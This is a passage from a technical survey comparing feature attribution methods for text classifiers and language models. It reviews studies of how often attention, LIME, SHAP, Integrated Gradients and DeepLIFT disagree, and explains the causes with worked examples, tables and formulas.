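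The test somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient is computed for the same decision that the removals are meant to overturn, while attention weights aren't tied to any class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a large attention weight might mark a hidden state that influences some other class. Still, the result rules out the defence that attention describes its own layer well and only misleads when someone maps the weights back onto words.

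Serrano and Smith tested the recurrent models that apply attention to whole sentences by removing the sentence with the most attention and, separately, a random one. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. They suspect that the relevant information often occurs in several places, so the remaining sentences are enough for the model to reach the same decision.

### Six methods on two kinds of model

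After 2019, several researchers judged explanation methods by how well they correlated with other methods. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation". One group changed how a BiLSTM's hidden states develop in training and cited the higher correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients as a sign of success. Another group found that forcing attention onto fewer words lowered the correlation, and counted this against sparse attention. Both arguments depend on the established methods agreeing with one another.

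Neely and colleagues tested that assumption. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) reported, from an earlier version of the experiment, that in most cases none of the methods agreed. The full study of 2022 covers five datasets. SST-2 and IMDb are sentiment tasks with a single text, while MNLI, SNLI and Quora (recognising duplicate questions) have pairs of texts. The researchers trained three copies of each model from different random starts and explained each copy's predictions on 500 test texts.

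They compared attention (rollout for DistilBERT, raw weights for the BiLSTM), LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The table below sorts the 15 pairs of methods into four groups and averages the published taus in each group. The last column contains the two pairs in which one method builds directly on the other (Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP). The column before it contains the other four pairs among those four methods.

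| Model and texts | Attention with the other five | LIME with the four gradient-type methods | Gradient-type pairs, different basis | Gradient-type pairs, same basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | .13 | .48 | .84 | .92 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | .22 | .61 | .72 | .90 |
| BiLSTM, MNLI | .24 | .28 | .45 | .72 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | .27 | .21 | .24 | .62 |
| BiLSTM, Quora | .05 | .19 | .27 | .68 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | .10 | .16 | .05 | .48 |
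| DistilBERT, IMDb | .19 | .08 | .13 | .52 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | .22 | .15 | .20 | .49 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | .17 | .10 | .09 | .47 |
| DistilBERT, Quora | .14 | .07 | .06 | .53 |

On the BiLSTM, the gradient-type methods agree closely about sentiment, with all six pairs correlating above 0.8 on SST-2. Nearly all of that agreement disappears on DistilBERT. Attention rollout correlates with the other methods at 0.05 to 0.27, and LIME and DeepLIFT correlate at 0.003 on the Quora questions. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP would be expected to rank words similarly because both approximate Shapley values, but their tau is only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT, compared with 0.22 to 0.81 on the BiLSTM.

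Each average covers about 1,500 texts and has a standard error of around 0.004, so the 0.06 between LIME and DeepLIFT on SST-2 is clearly above zero, but the 0.003 on Quora is not. Across individual SST-2 texts, the taus between the two methods have a standard deviation of 0.17, close to the 0.16 expected for random rankings of 20 tokens. On a single sentence, the two methods agree hardly more than random rankings would.

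Neely and colleagues also calculated Spearman's and Pearson's correlations and got similar results, so the choice of tau doesn't explain the low figures. But they give an example in which tau understates how much the methods agree. On one SST-2 sentence, the average tau over all the methods was 0.01, although every method except Integrated Gradients highlighted the word "technically".

They also tried attention flow, the second of Abnar and Zuidema's methods, which treats the layers as a network of pipes and the attention weights as the pipes' capacities. Other researchers had argued that its scores are Shapley values too. Its tau with the other five methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 on four datasets. (On IMDb, the texts were too long for the computation.)

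#### How the task and the scoring affect the figures

On the BiLSTM, agreement is much higher for single texts than for pairs. Neely and colleagues attribute this to the type of task, but the model also differs between the two. For a pair, the BiLSTM encodes each text separately, and its last layer receives the two weighted averages, their absolute difference and their product. The single-text version doesn't have this step, so the lower agreement on pairs could come from harder questions, a more complicated network or both. DistilBERT processes a pair as one long text, and its agreement shows no clear difference between the two types of task.

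Neely and colleagues closely followed the BiLSTM and training of Jain and Wallace but found a much weaker correlation. Jain and Wallace found a tau of about 0.39 between attention and gradients on SST, while Neely and colleagues found 0.11 between attention and Integrated Gradients on nearly the same data. The gradient scores differ in at least two ways. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed, which leaves the attention weights as factors in the gradient, and they took absolute values. Attention weights are never negative, so they are easier to match with unsigned scores than with signed ones, which put a word that counts heavily against the predicted class at the bottom. The correlation of about 0.4 between attention and gradients in a BiLSTM therefore applies to one particular kind of gradient score.

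The test with uniform weights allows a rough check of Wiegreffe and Pinter's point on DistilBERT. If low agreement is a sign that the model hardly uses attention, rollout should agree best with the other methods on the datasets where uniform weights reduce accuracy most. Four of the five datasets fit this pattern. Accuracy drops by 18 points on MNLI, 10 on SNLI, 6 on Quora and 2 on SST-2, and rollout's average tau falls in the same order, from 0.22 to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.10. IMDb doesn't fit, because accuracy drops by only 1 point but the average tau is 0.19. Five datasets are too few to settle this, and even the highest average tau is low.

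### News topics, and which methods agree with their own kind

Krishna and colleagues ran their text experiment on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. They explained an LSTM's predictions for all 7,600 test items. The LSTM, a recurrent network like the BiLSTM but one that reads in only one direction, had 91% accuracy. The six methods they compared were LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. They did not include attention.

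They describe the disagreement as severe. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. The other measures showed less disagreement. Plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with the 25% expected by chance. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, well above any that Neely and colleagues found for LIME on DistilBERT. KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

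The gradient methods correlated highly with one another. Even Integrated Gradients, the least typical of them, was closer to the other gradient methods than to LIME or KernelSHAP. A year later, Kamp and colleagues found nearly the opposite on sentence pairs, where LIME and Partition SHAP agreed more closely than any other two methods.

The type of model probably accounts for part of this conflict. Krishna and colleagues used a recurrent network, and Kamp and colleagues used DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues tested both kinds and found a difference in the same direction. Gradient-type methods with different bases agreed more with one another than with LIME on all five datasets for the BiLSTM, but on only two for DistilBERT. Gradient methods thus seem to agree with one another less consistently in transformers than in recurrent networks.

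Sampling noise may partly explain why LIME was close to one approximation of Shapley values and not to the other. An AG News item has about 44 words, and KernelSHAP estimated a score for each from 500 random subsets. Krishna and colleagues checked that more subsets would not change the scores much, but they measured the change by Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues showed on tabular data that this distance can stay small while the top features change. KernelSHAP and LIME agreed on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where the features were whole regions of a picture. This fits the idea that KernelSHAP's estimates get worse when there are many features, but a direct test would have to repeat the runs on the same texts and compare the results.

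### Medical abstracts in 2026

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* tests a larger and more recent transformer than DistilBERT, with about 400 million parameters compared with 67 million. The model had no training on the task. It received an abstract and descriptions of five disease categories, scored how well the abstract supported each description, and predicted the best-supported category.

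The study compares five methods. SHAP and LIME used 1,000 variants of each text. Occlusion is leave-one-out with a mask token in place of the word. The last two are gradient times input and "attention times gradient", which multiplies the final layer's attention weight on a token by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Unlike raw attention, this product depends on the class and can be negative. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the methods' top 20 tokens:

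| | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .31 | .25 | .26 | .19 |
| LIME | | .23 | .28 | .25 |
| Occlusion | | | .29 | .28 |
| Gradient times input | | | | .30 |

The Jaccard index averaged 0.27 overall, meaning two methods typically shared a little over 40% of their top tokens. Random rankings of a 200-token abstract would give an index of about 0.05, so the methods agreed far more than they would by chance.

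These averages come from only five texts. The study measured the model's accuracy on 5,000 abstracts but compared the methods on one correctly classified abstract per category, chosen because it contained clear medical terms. Results vary widely between texts. SHAP and LIME have an index of 0.53 on the cardiovascular abstract and 0.14 on the "general" one. The study concludes that methods of the same family agree best, citing SHAP with LIME (0.31) and gradient times input with attention times gradient (0.30). But gradient times input and occlusion, which belong to different families, have an index of 0.29, and with five texts a gap of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful.

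Two sets of 20 different tokens can have an index of 0.48 (13 shared) or 0.54 (14 shared), but nothing in between, so the 0.53 must come from smaller sets, perhaps because repeated words counted only once. The true chance level is therefore uncertain, though it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that the methods overlap.

The study's main claim is that the methods agree more where the model performs better. The model recognised 86% of the tumour abstracts and 6% of those in the general category, and the average agreement index was 0.34 for the tumour category and 0.17 for the general one. All five methods selected "metastatic" in the tumour abstract, but no token was common to all five in the general one. The claim is plausible, since the methods are more likely to agree when a text has one decisive word. But the study compared them on only five texts, all of which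 the model classified correctly. The difference between 0.34 and 0.17 could as easily reflect the particular abstracts as the categories, and the study calls for a larger sample before anyone generalises the category averages.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and KernelSHAP for DistilBERT on SST-2 by inspecting the results, without measuring agreement. Integrated Gradients highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often favoured punctuation, common function words and the special classification token. SHAP's scores varied noticeably from run to run. The difference between Integrated Gradients and rollout is consistent with the tau of 0.05 that Neely and colleagues measured for the same two methods, model and dataset. Kancharla concludes that Integrated Gradients is the most faithful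 of the three, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which is closer to plausibility.

### Models that generate text

A classifier has one output to explain. A model that writes a reply produces a long series of tokens, and an attribution can concern a single one of them or the whole reply. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the whole reply. If $p$ is the prompt and $r$ the reply, the score of prompt token $i$ is

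$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } i \text{ unknown})} .$$

The score is high if knowing the token makes the reply much more probable. The denominator is a weighted average of the reply's probability with each vocabulary token in position $i$, where each token's weight is the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The method is related to leave-one-out, but it needs no mask or padding token because it averages over possible tokens instead of removing one.

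Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight models and seven prompts to study, among other things, how stable the models' replies are and how sensitive they are to single tokens. Its agreement with another method can be measured only if both explain the same thing. Liu and colleagues' gradient scores for LLaMA, for example, concern one candidate next token and could differ from $A_i$ for that reason alone.

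The agreement figures from Jain and Wallace to the DeBERTa study all come from models that choose among given answers, so they may not apply to a model that writes a paragraph.

### Patterns across the studies

The drop in agreement from recurrent networks to transformers is the best supported pattern. Jukić and colleagues also found it, using partly different datasets and their own trained models. But both studies used DistilBERT as their only transformer. It differs from the BiLSTM in size, pretraining and how it splits words into tokens, so architecture may not be the only cause of the drop. The DeBERTa study doesn't resolve this because it included no recurrent model, and a Jaccard index can't be converted into a tau.

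Methods that share a calculation agree in every setting tested so far. On DistilBERT, the lowest tau between two such methods is 0.39, and the highest between any other two is 0.29. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, whose formulas are closely related. Methods can share an aim and still disagree, as do Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate Shapley values.

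Whether attention disagrees with the other methods more than they disagree with each other depends on the model. In BiLSTMs it usually does, though Jain and Wallace found an exception on SNLI, as did Neely and colleagues. On DistilBERT, attention rollout agreed with the other five methods better, on average, than Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agreed with DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, on all five datasets. Running the 2019 test on DistilBERT with these methods would therefore give as much reason to reject DeepLIFT as to reject attention.

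The family whose methods agree most with one another differs between the studies' models and tasks, so the studies don't support a general ranking. Gradient methods agree most on the AG News LSTM, while LIME and Partition SHAP agree most on DistilBERT with sentence pairs. Agreement is clearly higher on single texts than on pairs for the BiLSTM, but not for DistilBERT.

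## Why correctly computed methods give different rankings

Two attribution methods can rank the words behind a prediction differently even when both are computed correctly. This can happen even in a model with three words.

### Two redundant words

Suppose that a review contains the words "wonderful" and "superb", and that either of them alone is enough for the model to rate it as favourable. A third word, "pleasant", adds a little more. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the three words, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for the baseline, where it is absent. Values in between stand for embeddings part of the way from the baseline to the word. The model's score is

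$$f(a,b,c) = 1-(1-a)(1-b)+0.3c .$$

The score is 1.3 for the full text and 0 for the baseline. Its derivatives with respect to the three words are $1-b$, $1-a$ and 0.3. When all the words are present, they equal 0, 0 and 0.3, so the gradient assigns zero to the two strongest words. Gradient times input gives the same scores because every input is 1.

Leave-one-out agrees with the gradient. Removing either "wonderful" or "superb" leaves the score at 1.3, because the other word makes up for the loss. Removing "pleasant" lowers the score to 1.0.

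Integrated Gradients moves all three words from 0 to 1 together. At a point $t$ along the way, the derivative for "wonderful" is $1-t$, and its average over the path is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = 0.5 .$$

"Superb" also gets 0.5, and "pleasant" gets 0.3. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words can be added, give the same scores. Adding "wonderful" raises the output by 1 if it comes before "superb" and by 0 if it comes after. Each case makes up half of the possible orders, so "wonderful" averages 0.5.

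| Method | "wonderful" | "superb" | "pleasant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without the input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of −1, yet both are correct. The gradient and leave-one-out show that changing either strong word alone would make no difference, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the whole 1.3 among the words. Each set comes from one gradient method and one perturbation method, so the disagreement doesn't follow the usual division between those families.

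Redundancy of this kind is probably common in real texts, as Serrano and Smith suspected.

### LIME's answer depends on its neighbourhood

LIME fits a linear model to variants of the text with words missing, and a three-word text has eight variants. How it ranks "wonderful" against "pleasant" depends on the variants that contain only one of the two words. If "superb" is absent, the output is 1 with "wonderful" and 0.3 with "pleasant", a difference of +0.7. If "superb" is present, the outputs are 1 and 1.3, a difference of −0.3. LIME's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "pleasant" is a weighted average of these two differences. LIME therefore ranks "pleasant" above "wonderful" whenever a variant missing one word has more than 7/3 times the weight of a variant missing two.

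*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the weights that LIME's software uses by default. For a three-word text, variants missing one word get a weight of 0.76 and variants missing two get 0.24, a ratio of 3.2. A fit to all eight variants with these weights gives scores of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.29, so "pleasant" ranks first. A much narrower kernel gives the leave-one-out scores, and a very wide one gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model but gives variants missing one word the same weight as variants missing two, so it ranks "wonderful" first.

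Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). Two people who ran LIME correctly with different widths could therefore disagree about whether the word counted for or against the prediction.

### What attention weights leave out

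Suppose the review also ends with a full stop. The model's attention layer gives the full stop a weight of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 among the three words, but the full stop's vector points in a direction that has no effect on the last layer's output. The output is still $f$. Raw attention ranks the full stop first by a wide margin, while the gradient and perturbation methods all give it a score of zero.

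An attention weight is only one factor in what a token contributes. The model multiplies the weight by a vector, and later layers determine how that vector affects the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues that partly corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the size of its vector. The correction would not help here if the full stop's vector were large, because the vector would still have no effect on the last layer's output.

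The example ignores that deleting the full stop in a real model would free 0.8 of the attention for the other words, which might well change the output. Leave-one-out would then give the full stop a nonzero score because of that shift in attention, even though its own vector contributed nothing.

### Interactions between words

Multiplying out the formula shows where the disagreement about "wonderful" and "superb" comes from:

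$$f = a + b + 0.3c - ab .$$

The last term is an interaction, an effect that depends on two words together. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods by how they treat interactions. A "pure" effect is the change in output from adding a word to the empty text, so it ignores interactions. A "full" effect is the drop in output from removing a word from the complete text, as in leave-one-out, so it includes the whole of every interaction the word takes part in. Shapley values are "partial" effects, which split each interaction equally among its words. For "wonderful", the three effects are 1, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − ½ = 0.5. "Pleasant" takes part in no interaction, so all three of its effects are 0.3.

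Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that if two such methods remove words in the same way, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. In a model without interactions, the methods would agree exactly. Language models have many interactions, since "not" reverses the meaning of the words that follow and many phrases mean something that their words don't mean separately.

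Second derivatives can capture interactions between words, but only if a method includes the mixed derivatives. HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues for models that generate text, combines attention flow, second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. Its second-derivative term uses only derivatives with respect to a single token's embedding. If $f$ were the log-probability of the next token, this term would be zero for "wonderful" because $f$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. Masking "wonderful" alone would also leave $f$ unchanged. The interaction appears only in the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b = -1$, which HETA omits, so it would miss both redundant words, as leave-one-out does.

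### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices, some of which users make without noticing:

| Choice | Question it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What is the output when only some words are present? | Shapley values, KernelSHAP |
| Reference | What is the text compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the text? | Integrated Gradients |
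| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count as nearby? | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | How does each layer divide the credit it passes back? | DeepLIFT |

**Value function.** A method can replace an absent word without regard to the other words, or with whatever is likely given the words that remain. If "Los" is absent from "Los Angeles", a padding token hides it from the model, but a filler chosen to suit "Angeles" will almost always restore it, and "Los" will seem not to matter. Herbinger and colleagues treat this choice as the second main source of disagreement, besides interactions. In their numerical example, the model is $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, and $X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high. Filling each gap independently gives $X_4$ credit only for the term $2X_4$, while filling it based on the remaining features also gives $X_4$ credit for what it reveals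 about $X_3$.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a reference of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference. In the three-word review, if the reference still contained "superb", Integrated Gradients would return 0, 0 and 0.3, the same scores as the gradient.

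**Path.** The end points of a path fix the total credit, but the split between words depends on the route. If "wonderful" moves from 0 to 1 before "superb" moves, "wonderful" gets 1 and "superb" gets 0. The opposite order reverses the scores. Shapley values average over all such orders, while Integrated Gradients moves both words from 0 to 1 together at the same rate.

The diagonal also passes through points that correspond to no text. A second model, $1-(1-a^2)(1-b)+0.3c$, gives the same output as the first on all eight variants, because $a^2 = a$ when $a$ is 0 or 1. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are therefore also the same, but Integrated Gradients now gives 0.33 to "wonderful" and 0.67 to "superb". This change reflects a difference between the models that no combination of present and absent words could reveal. Perturbation methods have a related weakness, because a text with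 half its words missing is also unlike anything in most models' training data.

The choice of perturbation distribution can change the ranking, as LIME's kernel width does. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, since it considers only texts with one word missing.

**Conservation rule.** DeepLIFT passes credit back layer by layer, using a rule to divide it at each layer. Sarpong and Commey report a result by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT's basic rule and Integrated Gradients are equivalent for small differences from the baseline if the network has only linear layers and simple activation functions that never decrease. Attention and residual connections break this equivalence, and DistilBERT has both. This is consistent with the very low agreement that Neely and colleagues found between the two methods on DistilBERT. However, it can't fully explain why agreement was higher on the BiLSTM,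 which also has an attention layer and multiplies signals inside its recurrent units.

We can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods even when they don't share all of these choices. Leave-one-out and Shapley values consider different sets of altered texts, but with the same filler they can disagree only if the model contains interactions between words. The gap between their scores for "wonderful" is a sign that the model treats another word as a substitute for it. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far in concluding that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices.

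### One linear model for each neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts most of the methods into a single framework by showing that eight methods approximate the model with a linear one near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider and in what the linear model has to match.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
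|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus tiny random noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus larger random noise | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Gradient times input | Whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slope |
| LIME | Some features removed, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Some features removed, with Shapley weights | Output |
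| Leave-one-out | One feature removed | Output |

(The eighth method is a variant of LIME that adds random noise, and the row for Integrated Gradients assumes a baseline of zero.)

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear model. In the three-word review, the leave-one-out scores, with a constant of 1, reproduce the output exactly for the full text and for every variant missing one word, but they predict 1 for the empty text, where the true output is 0. The Shapley scores, with a constant of 0, are exact for the full and empty texts, but they predict 0.8 for the text without "wonderful", where the true output is 1.3. Every linear model is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the eight variants.

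If the model is linear, the theorem no longer implies an error, but the methods can still rank the features differently. For example, if a model has weights of 2 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 3, the plain gradient gives the weights, 2 and 1, and ranks the first feature higher. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the weights times the inputs, 2 and 3, and ranks the second feature higher. The rankings differ because, as before, the gradient measures sensitivity and Integrated Gradients measures saliency.

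This distinction mattered more than the usual families in experiments by Han and colleagues, who explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimated life expectancy from a country's health and economic data. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad produced similar scores, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were closer to LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out than to the other two gradient methods. The researchers also tested how well each method picked out features that didn't matter, by changing the features it ranked as unimportant. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the change was added random noise, and the other five methods did best when the features were set to zero.

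The framework from Han and colleagues explains why disagreement between methods is possible and often unavoidable, but it doesn't predict how much the methods will disagree on a given text. Their data were tables of continuous numbers, not texts. They also state that none of the eight methods is suitable for discrete inputs in general, and words are discrete. DeepLIFT doesn't fit the framework, and they did not analyse attention weights.

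### How much baselines explain

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, claim that disagreement "is mainly caused by different baselines". They generated data from known formulas, trained neural networks on the data and compared the attributions with the true effects. In one formula, a feature had a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. Its average attribution was about 2 when the baseline was zero, but about 0 when the baseline was the feature's average.

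Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose two features both have a coefficient of 1, their averages are 0 and 2, and their values in one case are 1 and 2.5. With a baseline of zero, their scores are 1 and 2.5. With the averages as the baseline, their scores are 1 and 0.5. Across many cases, each feature's scores under the two baselines still correlate perfectly, because they differ only by a constant.

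Koenen and Wright measured this second kind of correlation for one feature at a time across 1,000 cases. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley approximations all tracked the true effects closely when the inputs were centred on zero or the baseline was the average, but plain gradients did not. They argue that most methods measure the same effects, only from different starting points.

However, their simulations could hardly have shown any main cause other than baselines. The formulas only added up the effects of uncorrelated features, so there were no interactions for the methods to divide differently. In the three-word review, every method uses the same baseline and the rankings are still opposite. Results on real text also count against baselines as the main cause. Neely and colleagues used the same baseline throughout, yet the gradient-type methods with different bases hardly agreed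 on DistilBERT.

### Padding, masks and zeros

Baselines may still account for part of the disagreement on text, which has no natural baseline. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the padding token's embedding as the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that this embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. It recommends the mask token, which BERT-style models learn to replace with a suitable word.

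*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares a model's output on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. At 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding, and at 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. For a single token, both were about 1.4. The mask is therefore closer to neutral in longer texts but not in very short ones. The paper suggests that training may have changed the padding embedding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* also favors the mask, but its objection to padding is nearly the opposite.

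A baseline is also not neutral just because the model's output for it is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking for a near-zero output, but note that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. Attributions that use the altered picture as a baseline could reflect that change. For text, they recommend the zero vector, but the evidence for it is mixed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in Integrated Gradients scores for a question-answering model and named the zero baseline as the suspected cause. It described choosing a better baseline as an open issue.

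Models that write text from left to right have an additional problem, because they usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token is a baseline with a meaning learned in training. Most of today's large language models have no equivalent, so two users of Integrated Gradients could reasonably choose different baselines.

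### Turning vectors into rankings

Gradient methods produce a vector for each token, which users have to reduce to a single number. Suppose one token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (0, 3), while another has the same embedding and the gradient (1, 0). The first token ranks higher by gradient norm (3 versus 1), but the second ranks higher by the dot product of gradient and embedding (1 versus 0). This may partly explain why, in the noun phrases that Kamp and colleagues studied, plain gradient almost always selected the noun while gradient times input often selected the determiner.

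The same method can give different rankings depending on whether tokens are ranked by signed or absolute scores. For three tokens with scores of 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33.

Another choice is whether to explain the model's probability or its logit, the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. For example, a classifier's logit might be −2 with neither of two favourable words, 2 with either and 6 with both. Each word always adds 4 to the logit, so the words don't interact on that scale. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, so on the probability scale the words are almost completely redundant, and adding the second has little effect. With two classes, the choice doesn't affect the order of plain gradient or leave-one-out scores, because a larger logit always gives a larger probability and the conversion multiplies all the gradients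 by the same factor. It can affect the order of Integrated Gradients scores and Shapley values, because they average gradients or output changes over many altered inputs, and the conversion rescales these by different amounts.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests eight versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each combination of two baselines, two step counts, and either probabilities or logits. If a report gives only the name "Integrated Gradients", readers can't tell which version was used.

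### Sampling error

Methods that rely on random samples can also disagree with themselves from one run to the next. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each of 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, using two BERT classifiers. Only the random seed changed between runs. The table shows how well the runs agreed with one another:

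| Variants per text | Spearman, Yelp | Spearman, MNLI | Shared words in the top five, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | .04 | .06 | 0.4 |
| 200 | .16 | .24 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | .37 | .52 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | .63 | .76 | 3.7 |

With 200 variants, two KernelSHAP runs on the same Yelp review typically shared about one of their top five words. Agreement was lower on longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the output, and that a random sample easily misses some of the combinations that matter. Adding words one at a time in 25 random orders gave much more stable rankings, with a correlation of .84 on Yelp. However, it took three minutes per review, compared with 3.5 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 variants.

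Noise limits how well a method can agree with any other. As a rough rule from measurement theory, a method whose repeated runs correlate at $r$ can correlate with a noise-free method at no more than about $\sqrt{r}$. On the Yelp reviews, this limit is about 0.4 with 200 variants and 0.6 with 2,000. Krishna and colleagues used 500 variants when they found correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and other methods. Their texts and models were different, but noise could plausibly explain much of that disagreement.

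The results of Yang and colleagues also show that the distance between scores, which Krishna and colleagues used to judge stability, can be misleading. With 25 variants, the mean squared difference between runs on Yelp rounded to zero, yet the rankings were almost unrelated.

### How training changes agreement

Jukić and colleagues asked whether training the model differently would make the methods agree more. They suspected that the disagreement came from "entanglement", where the hidden states for the different words of a text become so similar that each represents the whole text more than its own word. A method that traces credit back through such states might not be able to distinguish the words.

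They tried two penalties during training. "Conicity" is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state $h_i$ and the mean hidden state of the text, so penalising it pushes the states apart. "Tying" keeps each hidden state close to the embedding $e_i$ of its own word by penalising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert_2^2$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. For each penalty, the researchers chose the strongest setting that cost no more than three F1 points on validation data. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP:

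| Texts | BiLSTM, no penalty | BiLSTM, conicity | BiLSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .66 | .70 | .88 | .31 | .48 | .57 |
| SST | .65 | .90 | .86 | .28 | .27 | .60 |
| TREC | .52 | .98 | .93 | .35 | .34 | .53 |
| IMDB | .72 | .64 | .80 | .36 | .42 | .51 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset for both models. On SST, it more than doubled DistilBERT's average agreement, from .28 to .60, while the F1 score fell from .83 to .82. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by at most one point on any dataset, and the BiLSTM's by at most three.

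The experiment shows that the way a model is trained affects agreement, because the methods stayed the same. It doesn't show that entanglement was the cause. Conicity directly targets the similarity of hidden states, but it made practically no difference to agreement for DistilBERT on SST and TREC, and it lowered agreement for the BiLSTM on IMDB. Jukić and colleagues also cite the rise in agreement as a sign that the penalties reduced entanglement, which assumes the link the experiment was supposed to test.

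A simpler explanation for the effect of tying is that a hidden state that stays close to its own word's embedding can carry less information about other words. This leaves the model less room for interactions between words, and methods tend to agree when there are few interactions. Jain and Wallace's averaging model, which doesn't mix words in its hidden states, also had much higher agreement than their BiLSTM. Neither explanation has been tested, and they overlap because mixing words naturally produces entangled states. In either case, tying produces a different model, so we can't use the higher agreement to decide which attribution was right for the untied model.

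### Easy and ambiguous texts

Jukić and colleagues expected the methods to agree most on texts that the model learns easily. They sorted texts by how often the model classified them correctly over five rounds of training. Easy texts were right all five times, ambiguous ones two or three times, and hard ones never. The average Pearson correlations turned out as follows:

| Texts | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, tying | Ambiguous, tying | Hard, tying |
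|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .28 | .48 | .40 | .52 | .74 | .57 |
| SST | .24 | .36 | .30 | .57 | .63 | .55 |
| TREC | .33 | .50 | .32 | .49 | .62 | .40 |
| IMDB | .34 | .42 | .36 | .48 | .59 | .51 |

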